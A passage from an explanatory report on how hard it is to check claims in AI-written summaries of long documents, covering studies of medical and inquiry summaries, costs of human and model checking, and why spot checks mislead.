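3. An appendix on methods says that since January 2024, staff have recorded differences of less than £10 as "adjustments" and no longer as errors.
4. A list at the end of the report includes 120 adjustments for 2024.

The two tables are enough to refute "steadily", because the rate rose between 2022 and 2023. From the tables alone, someone might correct the summary to "Error rates fell overall, despite a rise in 2023", which is better but still relies on the 2024 figure being comparable with the others.

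| Year | Errors recorded | Published rate | Adjustments | Rate by the old definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 400 | 8.0% | – | 8.0% |
| 2022 | 300 | 6.0% | – | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 350 | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 250 | 5.0% | 120 | 7.4% |

The last column isn't in the report, so the checker has to add the 120 adjustments to the 250 errors, which gives 370 out of 5,000, or 7.4 per cent. By the old definition, the rate was lower in 2024 than in 2021 but had risen two years in a row. The reported fall in 2024 came entirely from the new definition.

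If the report did not list the adjustments, nobody could calculate the last figure. The claim that errors became rarer between 2023 and 2024 would then be unsupported, although nothing in the report would contradict it.

An automatic check that searches for passages similar to the claim would probably miss the appendix, which mentions only "adjustments" and "differences". A model given the entire report would have the appendix, but would still have to connect the new rule to the number it affects in chapter 5.

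### Submissions to a public inquiry

Summaries of submissions to an inquiry often include a claim about the balance of opinion, such as "most submitters want stricter rules". To check it, somebody has to read every submission and decide how to count the unclear ones. For example, one submitter might want stricter rules only for large firms, and another might want the existing rules enforced.

In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B, a model now long out of date, for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model summarized five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The prompt asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers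 and context.

Five ASIC employees rated these summaries and others written by people, without knowing that a model was involved. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 points and the model's scored 35. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives some of the scores by criterion, each out of 15. The model scored 10 on coherence, close to the human summaries' 12, but it scored 5 on summarizing the mentions of ASIC, where the human summaries scored 15. Mentions may be anywhere in a submission, so summarizing them requires going through the whole text, whereas a summary can be coherent even if it leaves out half the source.

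Assessors also complained that the model sometimes missed a submission's central point and emphasised minor points. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI summary he described was bland but not misleading, whereas Amazon's draft report said that some of the summaries contained misleading information.

The trial has little bearing on current models, and the testers had only a week to optimize the model and the prompts. The published scores also don't show whether the model got the balance of opinion right, because none of the criteria Wright describes covers agreement among the submissions.

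### A patient's course

The order of events matters in medical records, as it does in novels, and the evidence for it is spread over many entries. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that includes the "hospital course", an account of the stay.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared hospital course summaries written by doctors and by a program for 100 stays of four to eight days. The program used a form of merging in which GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the individual notes and GPT-4 combined these into daily summaries. GPT-4 then used the daily summaries to list what had changed from one day to the next. The final account relied mainly on the summarized admission note, the first day's summary and these lists.

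Junior doctors had three minutes to improve each version, and senior doctors then compared the edited pairs without knowing which was which. The program's accounts needed less editing and were more complete. But the senior doctors judged that the doctor's account contained less invented or wrong information in 52 of 200 comparisons, and that the program's account contained less in only 19. They rated most of these differences as slight, and they attributed many of the errors to awkward language and a wrong sequence of events.

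Small and colleagues write that using summaries of summaries "frequently led to chronological inaccuracies", and some of the errors remained after a doctor's edit. Merging summaries caused the same problem with novels. Newer models can read longer records at once and so don't need this workaround, but the study tested only the merged version.

A summary can also give the wrong reason for a medical decision. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), doctors wrote 70 invented patient records, each covering ten contacts with a general practice over at least two years. Other doctors and GPT-4 then summarized them. Reviewers found about as many inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries (11) as in the doctors' (12).

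They labeled only one of these errors a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the patient's blood sugar control was worsening. According to the reviewer, who had the full record, the doctor increased the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet done the repeat blood test. GPT-4 gave the usual reason for a higher dose instead of the actual one, which resembles the false motives in summaries of novels.

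Several studies report mistakes about time. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that presented a chronic condition as a new complaint or attributed an old test result to the current visit. Giving the model a few examples of good summaries made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries of hospital records accurate. The exceptions mainly involved rare illnesses and how events were related in time.

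*CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a program that reconstructs mental health patients' histories from their records, comes closest to separating the two kinds of error. A language model judged 52 summaries and found only 5 distorted claims, but 257 events placed at the wrong point in time. Every summary was rated in the top band for faithfulness. The program still placed about 96 per cent of events correctly, but a typical faithfulness score would have missed nearly all of its mistakes.

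Human annotators reviewed the judge's findings and could mark any of them as not a mistake. This can remove false alarms but is less suited to finding errors that the judge missed. The summaries also left out about half of the medical concepts in the records, and a judge that checks only the claims in a summary can't detect such omissions.

Raters disagree about inferences in medical summaries. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had pairs of junior doctors rate GPT-4o's summaries of 31 phone calls about suspected heart attacks. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven contained inferences about the timing of events that nobody had stated in the call. Several times, a drug was listed as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready.

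Some raters also penalized medically reasonable inferences. For example, the model concluded that a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state had a brain disorder caused by liver disease, a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. Agreement between raters was slight, with an average kappa of 0.19. Wrenn and colleagues recommend that future work score fabrications and valid inferences separately.

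### Facts that no single note contains

Some methods for checking medical summaries can't recognize support for a claim when it is spread over several notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had a language model split discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays into facts and look for each fact in the earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8 per cent of the facts in the doctors' own summaries, compared with 65.4 per cent of those in summaries by Llama 3.3.

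The doctors did not necessarily invent the four facts in five that lacked support. Many of their statements may concern decisions made on the day of discharge, which earlier notes couldn't contain. Dua and colleagues also mention clinical synthesis, in which a doctor draws a conclusion from the record as a whole. When the program divides the notes into chunks, a fact counts as supported only if a single chunk fully supports it. A statement that a patient's kidneys recovered over the week may need a test result from Monday and another from Friday. If these are in different chunks, the program will mark even a correct statement as unsupported. Some of the 34.6 per cent of Llama's facts that lacked support may be correct statements of this kind.

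Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a different kind of check with 46 clinicians. When a clinician clicks a sentence in a summary, the program opens the original note and highlights the most similar sentence. The clinicians rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. The summarizer never combines several notes in one sentence.

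That restriction makes checking simpler, but it leaves readers to work out how the patient's condition changed. If a summary said that a patient's kidneys had recovered, the same interface would highlight at most one test result. A clinician might take this as confirmation, although a single result can't show a recovery.

### The unknown share of whole-document errors

Most studies of summaries of long non-fiction give one score for all the claims in a summary, so the share of errors that concern the whole document is unknown. In April 2025, for instance, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries for *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. They rated the model's summaries about as correct as the doctors', but both reviewers trusted 95.5 per cent of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3 per cent of the model's. The model's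 summaries were less complete, which may explain the difference in trust, but a single correctness score can't show whether wrong accounts of a patient's course also contributed.

Evidence on meetings also doesn't distinguish errors of detail, such as a wrong date, from a wrong account of what the meeting decided. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compares 28 models and finds that summaries of meetings are less complete and less concise than those of most other conversations. Models that reason before answering did better on completeness but not on faithfulness, which the study reports only as a whole.

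*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) separates errors at the level of the whole conversation from errors within a single turn. Annotators checked Llama 3.3's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. About 24 per cent of the summaries had a conversation-level error, such as putting turns in the wrong order or attributing a remark to the wrong speaker. This figure evidently excludes omissions, because 29.7 per cent of the summaries left out a whole turn. About 62 per cent contained a false or invented detail from within a turn.

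Errors of detail were much more common in these summaries, but a summary has many more details to get wrong. The conversations had at most 20 turns, so a checker could read all the evidence in a few minutes. Putting two turns in the wrong order is a different mistake from misreporting the outcome. The study is more useful as a model for how to label errors than as evidence about long documents.

Other studies divide errors by type but not by how much of the document is needed to check the claim. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average was 1.55 for unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, so unsupported claims were the bigger problem. An unsupported claim may be an invented number or an overly broad conclusion, and we can't tell from the two scores which was more common.

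There is even less evidence on legal documents. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) states that no public collection of legal summaries with human ratings existed, and its own collection consists of 180 patent summaries by older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries of 100 court cases with a 26-item checklist. Some items have several values, and collecting these is closer to a whole-document task, but the checklist compares a model's summary with a reference summary, not with the case documents. The ASIC trial is the closest of these studies to finance, but it used submissions about audit firms, not company accounts.

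Single scores probably also hide some errors. Strictly speaking, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so a person's overall label should depend on the worst sentence. But *Averaging Bias* (2026) finds that people's overall labels follow the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst one. In a manual review, a substantial fraction of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained real errors. A summary with 20 correct figures and one false trend could easily get a good overall rating.

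## What it costs to check these claims

Researchers usually have book summaries checked by people who already know the books, so the published costs leave out the most expensive step, reading the source.

### What human checkers cost

For *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues paid readers $200 per book. Judging the five summaries of a book, including supplying quotations and reasons, took about 11 hours, with a standard deviation of more than six hours between readers. Each book had about 121 claims, so checking a claim took an average of 5.4 minutes and cost $1.65.

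Karpinska and colleagues paid similar rates, $1.66 to $2.77 per claim, when they had new readers judge 152 of the NoCha claims. The total was $285. These readers had also read the books beforehand.

The closest figure for local claims comes from a study of fact-checking on the web, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). Three annotators each labeled 1,952 claims from machine-written answers, taking 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per verdict. For each claim, they looked through up to ten web pages, recorded whether the claim was true and how important it was, and copied the passage that settled it.

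How a study pays its checkers may affect how long they take. *Attributable by Construction* measured how quickly people can verify claims, and it paid its annotators $30 an hour because payment per item would have rewarded rushing. A flat fee of $200 per book also rewards speed, so careful checking may take longer than 5.4 minutes per claim. The 11 hours would have cost $2.72 per claim at $30 an hour.

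None of these figures includes the time to read the book. The books in *FABLES* average about 121,000 tokens, or about 94,000 words if they have as many words per token as the NoCha novels. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words per minute and non-fiction at 238. At 260 words per minute, an average *FABLES* book takes about six hours to read.

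Someone who read the book only to check one summary would need about eight hours in total, or 20 minutes per claim. At the roughly $18 an hour that the *FABLES* readers earned, each claim would cost a little over $6. Checking all five summaries after one reading would cut the cost to about $2.55 per claim.

### What whole-book prompting costs

The whole-book experiment with Claude 3 Opus cost Kim and colleagues about $1,070 for 723 claims, or $1.48 each. Almost all of that went to processing the same seven books repeatedly. The books average about 98,000 tokens, so the 723 prompts total about 71 million tokens, which cost about $1,064 at Anthropic's list price of $15 per million input tokens. At the same price per token, checking all 3,158 claims in *FABLES* would have cost about $5,750, more than the $5,200 paid to the human readers.

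The same experiment would be much cheaper now. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens as of autumn 2026. Anthropic's prompt caching stores a processed text for reuse. Storing the book for five minutes costs a quarter more than processing it normally, but reusing it for each later claim costs a twentieth of the normal price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its most capable model, lists $10 per million input tokens and $1 for cached ones. OpenAI charges $2 and $0.20 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

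The table shows what it would cost per claim to have each model process the book, without the cost of its answers.

| Model | Book processed anew for each claim | Book kept in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, as in the 2024 experiment | $1.47 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.39 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.98 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $0.02 |

These are estimates from list prices, and models differ in how many tokens they split the same text into. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a claim, the answer would cost four cents, twice as much as reading the book from the cache.

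Price is no longer a good reason to check claims against a few retrieved passages instead of the whole book. We don't yet know how reliably current models judge claims about a whole document.

A model's verdicts can also help a person decide which claims to check. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus rejected 72 of the 723 claims. Checking only those at 5.4 minutes each would take about six and a half hours, compared with 65 hours for all of them. But the person would miss the 28 unfaithful claims that the model accepted.

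### A simple cost model

The following model shows how the cost of checking a summary depends on the kinds of claims in it. The result is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose someone who has not read a novel of 94,000 words wants to check a summary with 24 claims, four of which are about the whole book. The model makes three assumptions:

1. Each local claim takes three minutes, as in the study of web claims.
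2. The first whole-document claim requires reading the book, which takes 362 minutes at 260 words per minute.
3. Each whole-document claim then takes another five minutes to judge, which is about the average time per claim in *FABLES*.

Checking the 20 local claims takes 60 minutes. Checking the four whole-document claims takes 382 minutes, of which 362 are spent reading the document. The total is 442 minutes (7 hours 22 minutes), and the whole-document claims take up 86 per cent of it, although they are only a sixth of the summary's claims.

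| Whole-document claims, out of 24 | Time to check the summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h 12 min |
| 1 | 7 h 16 min |
| 4 | 7 h 22 min |
| 12 | 7 h 38 min |
| 24 | 8 h 2 min |

The first whole-document claim takes about six hours to check, and each further one adds two minutes. Removing three of the four from the summary would save only about six minutes.

The exact time per local claim matters little for a novel. If each took six minutes instead of three, a summary with only local claims would take 2 hours 24 minutes to check, and one with four whole-document claims would take 8 hours 22 minutes. The length of the source matters much more. An 8,000-word report takes about 34 minutes to read, so its readers can reasonably check every claim. The 1,479 news articles that Metropolitansky and Larson used to test VeriTrail would take about 65 hours to read.

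*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on a small scale. It timed people looking for errors in summaries of science fiction stories about 5,200 words long. The median time was 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary but 41 seconds over all clauses. The paper attributes the difference to annotators getting to know the story and the summary. The errors were wrong names and added or removed negations, so these were local claims, and knowing the source makes local claims faster to check too. The cost model leaves out this effect, so it probably overstates the time for local claims once somebody has read the book.

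### Why spot checks give false comfort

Reading a few passages at random takes much less time than the seven hours needed to read the whole novel, but it will probably miss the evidence against a false claim if only a few passages contradict it. Suppose a summary says that Hanna trusts her brother Piet to the end. The novel has 300 passages of about 310 words, and three of them contradict the claim, including the one in which she counts the till.

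A checker who reads 30 of the 300 passages, chosen at random, takes about 36 minutes and has a 73 per cent chance of missing all three contradicting passages. This is the chance that all three are among the 270 unread passages, 270/300 × 269/299 × 268/298 ≈ 0.73.

| Passages read, out of 300 | Reading time | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 min | 73% |
| 75 | 1 h 30 min | 42% |
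| 150 | 3 h | 12% |
| 189 | 3 h 48 min | 5% |

The checker has to read almost two thirds of the book to reduce the chance of missing the passages that contradict the claim to 5 per cent. If there is only one such passage, a checker who reads 30 passages will miss it nine times out of ten.

Finding no contradiction in a spot check should therefore barely raise anyone's confidence in a claim. Suppose one in ten claims of this kind is false, and three passages in the book contradict each false one. If someone checks 30 random passages and finds no contradiction, the chance that the claim is false falls only from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

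Real spot checks can easily do worse than the calculation suggests. It assumes that the checker recognizes a contradicting passage on sight, but a scene in which Hanna counts the till may look like ordinary shopkeeping to someone who doesn't know that she had trusted Piet with the only key. People also rarely choose passages at random. They look up the scenes the summary mentions, which are the ones most likely to fit it.

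A checker who reads in order can stop at the first contradiction. If three contradicting passages are scattered at random, the first one comes on average about a quarter of the way through the book, or after an hour and a half of reading. But if the claim is true, the checker has to read to the end, and nobody knows beforehand whether it is true.

Checking a sample of the claims has the same weakness as checking a sample of the passages. If one of 24 claims is false and the checker picks five at random, there is a 79 per cent chance of missing the false one. If the false claim is about the whole book, a checker who picks the five claims that are quickest to look up will almost certainly miss it.

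### How an average hides a false conclusion

If every claim counts equally, a summary with 25 claims scores 96 per cent when only its overall conclusion is false. A summary of the same length that gets the conclusion right but two dates wrong scores lower, at 92 per cent, although most readers would be better off with it.

Adding details makes the problem worse. If the summary with the false conclusion had 50 claims instead of 25, and all the new ones were correct, its score would rise to 98 per cent, but the reader would be just as wrong about the document.

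Scoring the two kinds of claim separately makes the error visible. If four of the 25 claims are about the whole document and one of those four is wrong, the summary scores 100 per cent on local claims and 75 per cent on whole-document claims. The second score is coarse because it is based on only four claims, but it shows which kind of claim to check.

Another option is to give important claims more weight. Krishna and colleagues weighted every clause equally and listed this as a limitation of their method, but warned that importance is hard to define consistently across fields and readers. Importance is easier to define for answers to questions. The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* labeled a claim "main" if it directly answered the question, but a summary usually has no question to answer.

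*LongEval* helped to establish the practice of judging summaries in small pieces. It surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73 per cent had no human evaluation of such summaries, and that most of the others asked people for one overall judgment. When annotators judged each clause instead, their scores for the science fiction summaries had an average standard deviation of 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 for overall ratings.

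To save work, Krishna and colleagues also tested having annotators judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as the full scores, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40 per cent. Judging half the clauses is a reasonable way to estimate a summary's average score or to compare summarizers. The team noted that it might miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but considered this unimportant because summaries at the time had many. Newer summaries probably have fewer errors, so this limitation matters more now.

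Checking only a sample of the claims usually still requires reading the whole document. If a checker picks 12 of the 24 claims in the cost model at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the four whole-document claims is among them. The checker then has to read the whole book and saves about 40 minutes out of more than seven hours. Even in *LongEval*, where the sources had only a few thousand words, three of five annotators said that highlighted passages could not replace reading the whole text, and *LongEval* recommends telling annotators to read all of it.

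### What a reader can do

A reader with only half an hour can start by marking the claims about the whole document. Words like "throughout", "increasingly", "mostly", "never" and "because" are useful signs, and so are sentences about a theme or an overall result. Marking them takes a minute or two and shows which parts of the summary a quick search can't confirm. But the wording doesn't always show that a claim is about the whole document. "The committee rejected the proposal" seems to describe one event, but if the committee voted on it three times, the reader needs to know about all three votes.

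For each marked claim, it is best to look first for a passage that refutes it. This works best for claims with "never", "all" or "steadily", because a single counterexample is enough. In the invented report on benefit payments, the counterexample is the one year when error rates rose.

Searching for the people involved is usually a better way to check a claim about a motive than searching for the words of the claim. To check whether Hanna left because of the fire, for example, a reader could search for "Piet". The annotators for *LongEval* used keyword searches constantly, and one found them useful for names but less so for emotions and words with synonyms.

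Searching for a passage that refutes the claim and finding none is weak evidence that the claim is true, for the same reason that a clean spot check is. Finding such a passage can also mislead, since a later chapter may show that the speaker was lying, so the reader should at least check what happens next.

The fastest way to check a claim about a whole document is to ask someone who already knows the document. At the *FABLES* rate of 5.4 minutes per claim, a person who has read the book can judge four claims in about 22 minutes, while someone who hasn't read it needs more than six hours. For a court file, the right person might be a lawyer who worked on the case, and for a hospital record, a doctor from the ward.

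Such a person is hard to find. Kim and colleagues had to choose the books for their study from their readers' own lists. *LongNovel*, from 2026, still relied on 16 annotators specializing in Chinese language and literature, who worked without strict time limits.

People who know the source can also be wrong. They forget passages, and a report's author may prefer a flattering summary to an accurate one. It is probably better to ask them an open question, such as "Why does Hanna leave town?", before showing them the claim. In StorySumm, annotators accepted some nonexistent errors that GPT-4 had suggested, and a confident summary could influence a reader in the same way.

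If nobody knows the source, the reader can ask for a narrower claim and a reference to a passage that can settle it. "Error rates fell steadily" might become "The published error rate was 8.0 per cent in 2021 and 5.0 per cent in 2024", which takes a few minutes to check against the report's two tables. If a model rewrites the claim, the reader should look up every passage it cites, because models sometimes invent quotations or cite real but irrelevant ones.

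A narrower claim can be faithful and still mislead. Both rates are in the report, but they can't be compared because the agency changed its definition of an error. Narrowing can also remove a motive, as it did in the rewritten claim about Hanna's departure, so a reader who wants to know why she leaves still has to read the novel or ask someone who has.
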